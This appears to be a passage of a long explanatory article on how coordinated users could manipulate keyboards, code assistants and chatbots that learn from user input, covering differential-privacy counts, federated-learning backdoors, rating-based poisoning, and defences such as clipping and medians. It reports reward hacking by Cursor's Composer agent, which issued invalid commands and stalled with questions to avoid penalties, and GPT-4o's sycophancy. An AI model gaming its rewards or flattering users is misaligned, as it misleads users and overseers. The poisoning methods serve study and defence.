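A website can check each account's ratings for signs of manipulation, but the maker of a phone keyboard may choose never to see what each person types, because so much of it is private. The maker still needs the keyboard to learn from many people, since new names and slang keep appearing and one person's typing is too little to train a good model.

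Some keyboard learning stays on one phone and changes only its owner's suggestions. An Apple representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company's keyboard learns about its user this way, according to openparliament.ca.

Keyboard makers have mainly used two designs to learn from many people at once. In local differential privacy, each phone adds random errors to a short report before sending it, and the server corrects for those errors in the total. In federated learning, phones send changes to a model instead of text. Both designs make it hard for the company to find out what any one person typed, and just as hard to find out that thirty people deliberately typed the same thing.

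### Random reports and corrected totals

Suppose a keyboard maker wants to know how many people use each of 100 new words, one of which is "Harbour", and each phone has exactly one of them. With randomised response, a phone usually reports a word picked at random and is only slightly more likely to report its true word than any other. A single report therefore reveals little about its sender. But the company knows how often phones report the wrong word, so it can subtract the expected errors from each word's total.

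The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the amount of randomness. Whatever word a phone reports, that report can be at most e^ε times as likely from someone who has one word as from someone who has another. A lower ε means more privacy. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, give the formulas:

p = e^ε ÷ (d − 1 + e^ε)

q = 1 ÷ (d − 1 + e^ε)

estimated count = (reports of the word − n × q) ÷ (p − q)

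- d is the number of words.
- p is the chance that a phone reports its true word.
- q is the chance that it reports any given other word.
- n is the number of phones.

With 100 words and ε at 1, p is about 2.67% and q about 0.98%. If 50,000 of a million phones have "Harbour", the company can expect about 10,676 reports of it, including about 9,340 from phones that have a different word. The formula converts this total back to 50,000, with a typical random error of about 5,800.

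Each report of "Harbour" adds (1 − q) ÷ (p − q), or about 59, to the estimated count, and each report of another word subtracts about 0.58. A phone that really has the word reports it so rarely that these amounts average exactly 1. A fake account that skips the random step and reports "Harbour" adds about 59 with each report.

A thousand such accounts would add about 58,600 to the count, more than all 50,000 genuine users. If a thousand people instead typed the word and let their phones work normally, they would add about 1,000, which is well within the random error. The larger effect requires altered software that sends false reports, so the café's owner can't get it by typing. Cao and colleagues consider such an attack realistic because the random step runs on the user's own device.

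The company can't pick out the false reports either, because a report of "Harbour" looks the same whether it comes from a fake account, someone who typed the word, or one of the many phones that picked it at random.

### More privacy, more influence

The advantage of a false report depends on ε. The table uses the same formula with 100 words.

| ε | Number of honest users whose effect one false report matches |
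|---|---|
| 0.5 | 154 |
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

Stronger privacy makes each honest report less informative, so the server has to magnify the total more, which also magnifies false reports. Cao and colleagues proved that this conflict between privacy and resistance to poisoning exists in all three reporting methods they studied.

Companies have used values of ε across much of this range. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found an ε of 1 or 2 for each item that a Mac reported, although the total could reach 16 a day. An archived copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε of 4 for emoji and a limit of one report a day per device. Someone who types the same emoji a thousand times in a day therefore sends at most one report.

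The factor of 59 is also unusually high because simple randomised response works poorly with 100 words. Another method has each phone send a yes or no for every word. With ε at 1, the phone sends yes for its true word half the time and for each of the others 27% of the time. A false yes then adds only about 3.2 to the count. Cao and colleagues recommend this method or a similar one for long lists because it is more accurate. However, a fake account can send yes for several chosen words in one report.

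### Simulated attacks and three defences

Cao and colleagues tested three attacks on three datasets: invented data for a million users, records of alarm calls to the San Francisco Fire Department, and the cities in US census records. In the weakest attack, fake users sent random reports. In another, each fake user picked one of the items the attacker wanted to promote and then followed the normal method, including its random step. In the strongest, fake users sent whatever report would promote those items most.

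The table shows how many percentage points the strongest attack on the census data added to the combined estimated share of ten chosen cities, with ε at 1 and 5% fake users. The increases can exceed 100 points because the corrected estimates don't have to add up to 100%. In the last method, phones report a short code that several items share.

| Reporting method | No defence | Totals rescaled | Suspected fake users removed | Both defences |
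|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 272 | 43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Yes or no for every item | 158 | 46 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Shared codes | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Fake users who followed the normal method would add at most about 5 points in total, in line with their share of all users.

Rescaling adjusts the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%, but it still leaves the ten cities with an extra 43 to 46 points.

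To find fake users, the server looks for groups of items that appear together in too many reports. This worked well when every fake user said yes to the same ten cities. It failed with only one or two chosen items, when at most 0.1% of users were fake, or when each fake user promoted a different selection from the ten. With shared codes, it worked only for three to five chosen items.

Cao and colleagues designed another defence for attacks that promote a single item. It looks for a popular item that occurs with other items less often than it should. It identifies the promoted item but not the fake users, and works better when there are more fake users. A café promoting only its own name could therefore avoid detection by using few enough accounts.

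Keyboard makers also want to discover words that aren't on any list. One method builds popular entries piece by piece, keeping the most common beginnings at each step. With 5% fake users, the strongest attack put all ten of the attacker's chosen entries in the top 15. Fake users who followed the normal method got none of them into the top 20, even at 10% of all users.

That last result is the closest to repeated typing, and it suggests that typing alone has little influence on such a system. But the fake users divided their effort among ten items, and a group that repeated a single word would probably have more influence.

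### Adding the noise after counting

Gboard used local differential privacy to discover new words, with an ε of 10 per phone per day. The process took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes its replacement, which found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

A phone now encrypts its unfamiliar words and uploads them. Only an approved program can decrypt them, and it must run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the server's administrators can't inspect. The program limits how many words each phone contributes, counts them, adds random noise to the counts and keeps the words whose noisy counts pass an entry threshold.

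The program adds the noise after counting, so a fake account can't gain influence by leaving the noise out. A fake account should have about as much influence as a genuine phone, as long as the program also limits how often one phone can count the same word. Van Overveldt and Ramage do not mention such a limit, or manipulation in general.

The new system's reported ε is ln(3) per phone per week. In its simplest form, this guarantees that adding or removing one phone changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of 3. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. For ten phones acting together, the limit is a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which hardly limits them. The system can therefore stop one person from getting a word accepted alone, but a large enough group can still pass the threshold.

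Apple still added noise on the phone in the system it described in April 2025. The system checks whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on the phones of people who have opted in, and some phones send a random answer. Apple sets the amount of noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it. The system covers the descriptions people type to create custom emoji, called Genmoji, but not the words that the keyboard suggests. A few hundred people might be enough to make an invented term visible to Apple, but the term would not automatically become a suggestion, because Apple uses the results to evaluate and improve its models.

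### Sending changes to a model

To predict which word fits after "see you at the", a keyboard needs a model trained on sentences, not just a list of popular words. In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own text and returns an update, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server averages these updates and adds the result to the shared model.

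The model update a phone sends can still reveal what its user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered the words a person had typed, and even their order, in an attack on training for Gboard's next-word model. To prevent this, some systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server add up the updates without seeing any single one. However, the server then can't inspect a suspicious update or trace it to a phone.

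In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this. They simulated a keyboard with posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, treating each user as a phone and choosing 100 for each training round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular word after a particular phrase, such as "Bing" after "search online using".

When the server averages 100 updates, each one normally loses 99% of its strength. The attacker's phone therefore trained a model to make the desired suggestion and multiplied the resulting change by about 100 before sending it, so the change remained almost intact after averaging. A single such update in one round raised the model's success on the chosen phrase to nearly 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other text.

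Most rounds include none of the attacker's phones, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured average success over 100 rounds. Eight altered phones out of 80,000 were enough to reach an average success rate of 50%. When the attacker's phones only trained on false text and sent the resulting updates at normal strength, reaching the same rate took 400 phones according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000 phones, according to its results section.

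Only the use of phones with false text resembles repeated typing. But these phones had an advantage over most people who might join a campaign, because each trained on 1,000 altered sentences, while the ordinary users had written an average of 247 posts.

Some suggestions were easier to plant than others. Teaching the model to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria tastes" took a change half as large as teaching it to suggest the same word after "pasta from Astoria is", because "tastes" is much rarer than "is" and there was less ordinary text to compete with. Common target words were also easier to plant than rare ones. A café name like the Harbour might therefore be easier to plant than an invented name, especially after an unusual phrase.

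### Limiting what one phone can change

Altered updates have a large advantage only if they are very large. Clipping sets a maximum size for each update and shrinks any that exceed it. If the maximum is 15 and an update has a size of 1,500, clipping divides every number in it by 100. The system then adds random noise to the average, which can mask the contribution of a few phones.

Differentially private training is a privacy method whose two main steps are clipping and adding noise. It also weakened coordinated groups in the experiments by Solanki and colleagues. The method limits both manipulation and leaks of private text because both come from one phone having too much influence on the model.

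Clipping has little effect on an update from someone who types a few false sentences, because the update is probably a normal size. It matters more when one person types the same phrase thousands of times, because it limits the size of the update, so the manipulator needs more phones to have more influence.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested these defences in rounds of 1,000 phones, with an attacker who kept each update just within the limit. The attack still worked for some phrases when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000. An attacker can't choose which phones the server selects, so they would need to control about 5% of all participating phones to have 50 in a typical round. Five of the ten test phrases needed a change larger than 15, the limit in one of the tests. Tighter limits and more noise could stop the attack entirely, but they also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary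 text.

Secure aggregation complicates clipping because the server can't see individual updates and so can't measure them. Each phone has to clip its own update, and a phone running altered software might not.

Another option is to replace the average with the median, which a few extreme updates can't move far. In the Reddit test, this reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text from 19.3% to 16.2%, even when nobody attacked it. People type very differently, and the median discards much of what is unusual in their typing along with anything malicious.

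### How many phones an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research had greatly exaggerated the danger. Earlier studies of attacks meant to damage a model's general accuracy often assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. With about a billion installations of Gboard, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for phones that supply false data and 0.01% for phones that send altered updates. To alter updates, an attacker has to break into each phone's software, or buy phones at about $25 each and modify them.

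They ran simulations within these limits on handwritten characters, photographs and shopping records. According to the paper's introduction, false data from 0.1% of participants reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points with ordinary averaging. Altered updates from 0.01% reduced it by 4 to 10 points. A later section gives different losses for the handwriting data, about 5 points for false data and 2 for altered updates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

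With clipping, the loss was at most about 1 point. Limiting how much data each phone can use for training also made false data almost harmless. Both measures take little computation, and Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that production systems don't need the more complicated defences other researchers had proposed.

They measured general accuracy and did not test the kind of attack that would interest the café's owner. Such an attack can make a model suggest "Harbour" after one particular phrase with almost no loss of accuracy. They also assumed that the company already keeps out large numbers of fake accounts.

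Even so, their limits help in judging the Reddit experiment. Its eight phones with altered updates were 0.01% of the participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible. The 400 phones with false text were 0.5%, five times the researchers' maximum for that kind of attack. A targeted attack with altered updates therefore remains plausible against a system without clipping, but one that relies on typing looks very difficult on a keyboard with hundreds of millions of users. Using willing volunteers would avoid the need to break into phones, but reaching 0.5% of a billion users would take five million people.

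### Keyboards in 2025 and 2026

Google uses both clipping and noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports training and launching more than twenty Gboard models this way. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that had learned from users' data was trained using federated learning with differential privacy.

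Before training these models on users' typing, Google trains them on other text, including imitation phone conversations written by a larger language model. Manipulators can't add to that text by typing, but Xu and Zhang say that the later training on users' data is still critical for a model that Google intends to launch. Small models trained on users' typing also help Google choose the imitation text that it uses to train Gboard's proofreading feature. Typing can therefore indirectly influence a feature that never trains on it, though probably very weakly.

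*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a new way of training Gboard's models. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of calculating updates themselves. An approved program then calculates the updates in trusted execution environments on Google's servers, much as in the system for new words.

Daly and colleagues present this as an improvement in privacy and efficiency and don't discuss poisoning. But it should rule out the most powerful attack in the Reddit experiment, because a phone that sends only data can't multiply its update by 100. An attacker could still upload false text, though that method is much weaker.

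The new system also spreads influence more evenly across phones. The old one was more likely to select phones that were available more often, so a manipulator could have gained an advantage by keeping many phones charging on Wi-Fi. When the old system trained a Japanese model over 38 days, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it, with each phone taking part about equally often. For an English model trained over 5,000 rounds, the most rounds any one phone joined fell from eight to three.

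If the lower figure from the Reddit experiment applied to the Japanese model, a group would need 89,000 phones, or 0.5% of 17.8 million. Clipping and noise would probably raise that number. A smaller group would be enough for a language with fewer users, but the same amount of noise does more damage to a model trained on fewer phones, which limits how few phones can be used for training.

Google had not fully replaced the old system when the paper appeared. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model from the new system performed about as well as the old system's model, which was then in use.

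Apple has published less about its keyboard. Daly and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a federated system at Apple that led to models for its QuickType keyboard, and Apple (2024) lists private federated learning among the methods it uses to learn from data such as what people type. Neither source covers how Apple trained its keyboard in 2025 or 2026, so nobody can use them to calculate how many phones a manipulator would need.

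Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, by contrast, collects some of its users' typing. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft had up to 628 million sentences from 6.8 million users. Because Microsoft holds the text, it can filter it before training. It removes profanity and text in the wrong language, and replaces names with a general placeholder. If the filter recognised "Harbour Café" as a name, the model would never learn it, however many people typed it.

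SwiftKey's training also uses clipping and noise, and it allows each user only one sentence in each batch of about 64,000 sentences. Some users supplied around 67,000 sentences and others only 20. In the smaller of the two datasets, which had 280 million sentences, a user with 67,000 would supply about 15 sentences per batch without the limit. With the limit, that user would still appear in nearly every batch, while a user with 20 sentences would appear in about one in 200. Heavy typists therefore still have more influence, but much less than they would without the limit.

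None of these papers and company explanations describes a successful attempt to change what a live keyboard suggests to other people. Suliman and Leith attacked the model that Gboard was using, but their aim was to read what people had typed. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a company that can't see individual typing might notice a campaign only after a strange suggestion appeared. Researchers could test the effect of such a campaign directly by asking volunteers to type an invented phrase for several months, then checking whether the keyboards of people who had never typed it began to suggest it.

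## Models trained on accepts, rejects and ratings

A phone keyboard learns from the words people type. Code editors and chatbots can also learn from how people respond to a model's output. A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab or rejects it by continuing to type, and a chatbot's user rates a reply by tapping a thumb or heart icon. This preference feedback gives a manipulator less control than typing does, because people can judge only text the model has produced.

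### How an accepted suggestion changes the model

Cursor trains its Tab model with a policy gradient method. As a programmer types, the model assigns a probability to each edit it could suggest and to suggesting nothing, then picks one partly at random. The programmer's response is converted to a number called the reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward choices more likely in similar situations and low-reward choices less likely.

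Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified set of rewards. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show a suggestion when its chance of success is at least that high and to show nothing otherwise. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the cut-off would be 50%.

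In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion, according to Jackson and colleagues. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's method uses the same weights to write a suggestion and to decide whether to show it, so accepts can also change what the model writes.

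The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Accepts and rejects can therefore noticeably change a live product, at least when they come from all its users.

The method works properly only with responses to the current version of the model, which is why Cursor built the loop to take 1.5 to 2 hours. To keep pushing the model in the same direction, a manipulator would have to respond to each new version.

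### How many accepts a bad suggestion needs

This example is an illustration and not a known attack. Suppose Tab sometimes suggests an outdated payment library, a package of ready-made code, to programmers who are building booking pages for cafés. Ordinary users accept it 10% of the time, so its average reward is −0.15 and training discourages it. Then a group of coordinated accounts starts to accept it every time. If c is the group's share of the cases in which the suggestion appears, the overall acceptance rate is:

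c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

This exceeds 25% when c is more than one sixth. For instance, in 600 cases, 500 ordinary users would accept the library 50 times and the coordinated accounts would accept it 100 times, for a total of 150 accepts, or exactly 25%. One more case from the coordinated accounts would push the share above 25%.

The share depends heavily on how many ordinary users accept the suggestion anyway.

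| Ordinary users who accept | Share of cases the group must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 24% | 1.3% |

Attackers would therefore need a large group of accounts to promote a suggestion with an obvious fault, but might need very few if most programmers miss the fault. Coordinated accounts could also suppress a good suggestion by always rejecting it. If ordinary users accept it 30% of the time, the coordinated accounts would again need just over one sixth of the cases.

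The group needs to account for one sixth of the cases in which this particular suggestion appears, not one sixth of all Tab's activity. Almost no one could produce that much activity, since the model handles about 33 million requests every two hours. If ordinary users see the suggestion 500,000 times between updates, the group must add more than 100,000 accepts. If they see it 50 times, 11 are enough. Rare code is easier to influence for the same reason that a rare prefix in a search box is.

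### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the model can suggest only the outdated library or nothing. Usually it could also suggest something better. If programmers accept a modern library 60% of the time, the outdated one needs a higher acceptance rate, so the group's share must exceed five ninths.

The group also can't accept a suggestion that never appears. If the model rarely proposes the outdated library, even a large number of accounts will have few chances to reward it.

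Passing 25% doesn't make the model switch at once either. Each update changes the weights only slightly, and the effect of 11 accepts could easily be too small to distinguish from the random variation among millions of other responses. A small group can therefore dominate the feedback on rare code without having much effect on the weights. The model also uses the same weights for many kinds of code, so what programmers accept on hotel booking pages could strengthen or cancel the effect on café pages. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

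Privacy settings could make the group's task easier. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions only if the user has turned Privacy Mode off. If 60% of the ordinary users in the example had Privacy Mode on, only 200 of their 500 cases would be available for training, and the group would need just over 40 accepts instead of 100.

### Feedback on longer tasks

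Cursor also trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant decline. The feedback is noisy, and training needs large batches of it to make progress.

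When Cursor compared versions on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These outcomes are harder to fake than an accept, because a manipulator would have to leave the code in place and carry on working as if satisfied. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar measure for Copilot, a 20% increase in "accepted and retained characters".

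Composer also learned two unintended bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users expose this kind of cheating because they want the work done. Coordinated accounts would not expose it, because they would approve of the behaviour that other users dislike.

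Composer went through two training phases before it learned from live feedback, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor further trained an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, on data with an emphasis on code, then had it practice extensively in a close imitation of the Cursor environment. A manipulator's accepts would have to shift behavior that this training had already established.

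### What Copilot learns from

GitHub has described a less direct use of live accepts. To build Copilot's next-edit suggestions, it first trained a model on editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company. It then refined the model with rewards from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion. Outside users influenced the model mainly at the end, when GitHub tried the best candidates on a small percentage of real requests and measured how often people accepted or hid the suggestions. In one period, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates before one was good enough to release.

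Coordinated accounts might tip the choice between two candidates in such a test, but they couldn't use the test to add the outdated payment library to either candidate.

The newest Copilot model, from September 2026, replaces three models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains that some of the new model's training data consists of suggestions from the old completions model, filtered by another model that judged their quality. If users had planted a suggestion in the old model, the new one could learn it from this data without further input from them, unless the filtering model rejected it.

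GitHub's April 2026 policy also lets the company learn directly from outside users' responses. GitHub had previously trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees and saw acceptance rates rise in several programming languages. The policy excludes business customers but covers the free plan, so the data lacks many professional programmers and includes accounts that a manipulator can open for free.

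The policy covers modified suggestions, which contain users' own code, so training on them would let a manipulator supply text as well as judge it. The policy lists what data GitHub may use, but not how GitHub uses it. GitHub could treat an accept as a reward, as an example to imitate, or only as a way to choose good examples, and each would give a manipulator a different amount of influence.

### Hearts and thumbs in chatbots

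OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to train on conversations that users have rated. Meta has published the most detailed account of how a company uses such ratings to make its chatbot better liked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. They trained a separate program, called a reward model, on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. During further training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest.

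Hearts were one of three objectives. The other two, helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), each had their own reward model based on expert judgements. The researchers tested versions with heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Replies became more cheerful, and when hearts counted for too much, the model added repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

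Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so someone who gave a heart to all 50 replies they received in a day would supply as many hearts as ordinary users do over 50,000 replies. Han and colleagues also increased the share of hearted replies in the training data to 10%, or about 100,000 examples. A few hundred hearts from the Harbour Café's regulars would be less than 1% of these examples, but they might be nearly all of those about Millbrook.

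The researchers knew that some feedback was adversarial, but they did no major filtering and relied on the safety reward to counteract it. That reward penalises harmful replies, so it would not penalise a reply just for recommending a café.

A case that involved many more people began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update of GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and the next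 day began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

GPT‑4o's sycophancy is good evidence that ratings can help push a deployed model in a direction its developer did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that a small group of users could do the same. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and their ratings presumably moved the model because many of them shared a mild preference for agreeable replies. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

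Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew from Twitter in 2016, is an older and less clear case. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but the company's head of research did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If so, Tay learned from what people typed, as a predictive keyboard does, and not from ratings. If it only repeated the phrases, some of its worst messages involved no learning.

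### Planting a chosen claim

A manipulator would usually want something more specific than general flattery, such as a false statement about a rival. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant such a statement through ratings alone. The user writes prompts and rates replies, but can't edit the replies or the training data directly. The user first gets the model to produce the false claim in some of its replies, then rates those replies up and the others down. The claim needs to appear in only some replies because the user can't reward a claim that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears would change little.

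The researchers used two open models that are small for chatbots, each with 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They based their main results on one of them, Zephyr-7B, which they trained on 2,000 examples. About 1,800 were ordinary ratings from a public dataset, and 200 were poisoned. The planted content was a description of an invented animal, false financial news, or code that skips a standard security check on web connections.

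Their main training method, known as KTO, uses single ratings. For each rated reply, it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- f is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down.
- r is the natural logarithm of the reply's probability in the new model divided by its probability in the original model.
- z measures how far the new model's replies to that prompt have moved from the original model's overall.
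- β controls how much such changes count. The researchers set it to 0.1.
- σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and converts 0 to 0.5.

Before training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If a reply with a thumbs up becomes ten times as likely, r rises to about 2.3. With z still at 0, the loss falls to about 0.44. If the reply had a thumbs down, the same change would raise the loss to about 0.56. Training therefore makes approved replies more likely, whether or not they are true.

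The table gives the main results. The model chose between a planted answer and a normal one in the two-choice questions, and wrote its own answer in the open questions.

| Planted content | Type of question | Poisoned examples | Answers with the planted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
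| Insecure code | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Animal or news | Open | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Little change |
| False facts, preliminary test | Open | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

Before training, the model rejected the claim about the invented animal almost every time. After training, it chose the false statement 51% of the time, or 65% when the poisoned conversations more closely resembled the later test question. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% shows only that the model no longer reliably rejected the claim. The 65% is somewhat better evidence that it had come to believe in the animal.

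The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed. A developer who checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

Adding ordinary feedback gave little protection. With the false financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to counter the planted claim because they concern other subjects. They note that in other kinds of training, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data.

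### Where the attack was weak

The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. With up to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. It produced the planted content in 16% of answers only when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a share of a chatbot's ratings that no café could arrange.

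The limit on what users can write seems to explain much of this. When the researchers put 200 examples of the false answers directly into the training data, as an insider could, the model gave them in 93% of open answers.

Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so training only had to change which it produced more often, whereas teaching it a new fact means overriding what it learned before. If they are right, ratings could more easily make a chatbot favour one of several well-known cafés than teach it that a new one exists.

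The attack was also much weaker with another common training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of replies instead of single ratings:

loss = −log σ(β × (r of the preferred reply − r of the rejected reply))

With 200 poisoned pairs among 2,000, the planted claim about the animal appeared in 11% of two-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The paper is unclear on whether 11% is the total or the increase over the original model. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to KTO's, but on either reading it is far below 51% or 65%.

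One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so training can reduce it by making the rejected reply less likely, without making the preferred one common. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its own results. Its two models learned to prefer the poisoned reply in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, which made up 10% of the data, but this preference carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

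DPO doesn't reliably prevent poisoning, though. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested a small model that answers questions about images. When carefully made pairs were 8% of the training data, the model gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time on one task. On two of the three tasks, a strong effect appeared by the second pass through the data and remained through the fifth. But the attacker supplied training pairs, which a person who only rates replies can't do.

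Hillel and colleagues did not test the full attack on a commercial system. GPT-5 produced a requested false statement in about 43% of their attempts, so the first step works on a much stronger model. However, they had no way to train GPT-5 on the ratings. A company like OpenAI combines ratings with other rewards and may filter them first. Either practice could make a planted claim much weaker, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

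### Safeguards for preference feedback

Testing a new version before release is the most common safeguard, but it detects only the problems that the tests measure. The tests for the GPT-4o update gave mostly good results because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, but its measurements included thumbs up and thumbs down, which were a poor check on a model trained to earn better ratings. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to block a release over behaviour problems, even when the measurements look good.

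A planted claim is harder to test for than flattery because the company doesn't know the subject in advance. Standard tests don't include questions about cafés in Millbrook, for example. The company could run the same large sample of real prompts through the old and new versions of the model and look for answers that changed without an obvious reason. But the sample might not include a rare subject, and with a new version every few hours, people would have little time to read the differences.

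Developers could also limit how much each account can contribute. Neither of Cursor's posts about training on live feedback mentions such a limit. If Cursor counted each account's response to a particular suggestion only once per update, the 100 accepts in the earlier example would require 100 accounts. As with search suggestions, this would stop one persistent person but not a large group.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who each judge the same number of pairs. Even with equal contributions, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, ruin the result for everyone by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to the others.

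One proposal is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and use the median. Suppose five people's ratings imply that they value mentions of the Harbour Café at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 48. The average is 10, but the median is 1, and it would stay at 1 if the last person raised 48 to 1,000. Under certain assumptions, using the median leaves raters with little to gain from lying. In the worst case, a method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters.

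*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) gives a less favorable assessment of medians. In its model, raters want the system to choose their own rating as the median, so they report what they expect the middle rating to be instead of what they think. Medians are also hard to use in chatbots because the system needs enough ratings from each person to estimate that person's preferences, and most people who give hearts to one reply in a thousand will never supply that many.

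Developers can also give ratings less weight than other rewards, as Meta did, or discard a rating when the user introduced the claim being rated earlier in the conversation. The second measure would directly address the attack by Hillel and colleagues, because their user has to get the false claim into the model's replies before rating it. It would also discard some honest feedback, such as ratings from people who paste in an article and rate the summary.

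A final check can run just before the model shows its answer. According to GitHub, Copilot filters its replies for harmful or insecure content. Such a filter could catch planted code with a known security flaw, regardless of how the flaw got into the model, but it would not catch an outdated payment library that nobody had yet reported as unsafe.

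## What decides whether the effect lasts

Coordinated input usually stops at some point, for example when the friends of the Harbour Café lose interest or a client stops paying the seller. Whether the effect lasts after that depends on how the system stores old input and whether other people have started to choose the suggestion too.

### Totals that fade

Suppose an autocomplete system keeps a running total for each query. Every day it keeps 90% of the previous total and adds the new searches:

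today's total = 0.9 × yesterday's total + today's searches

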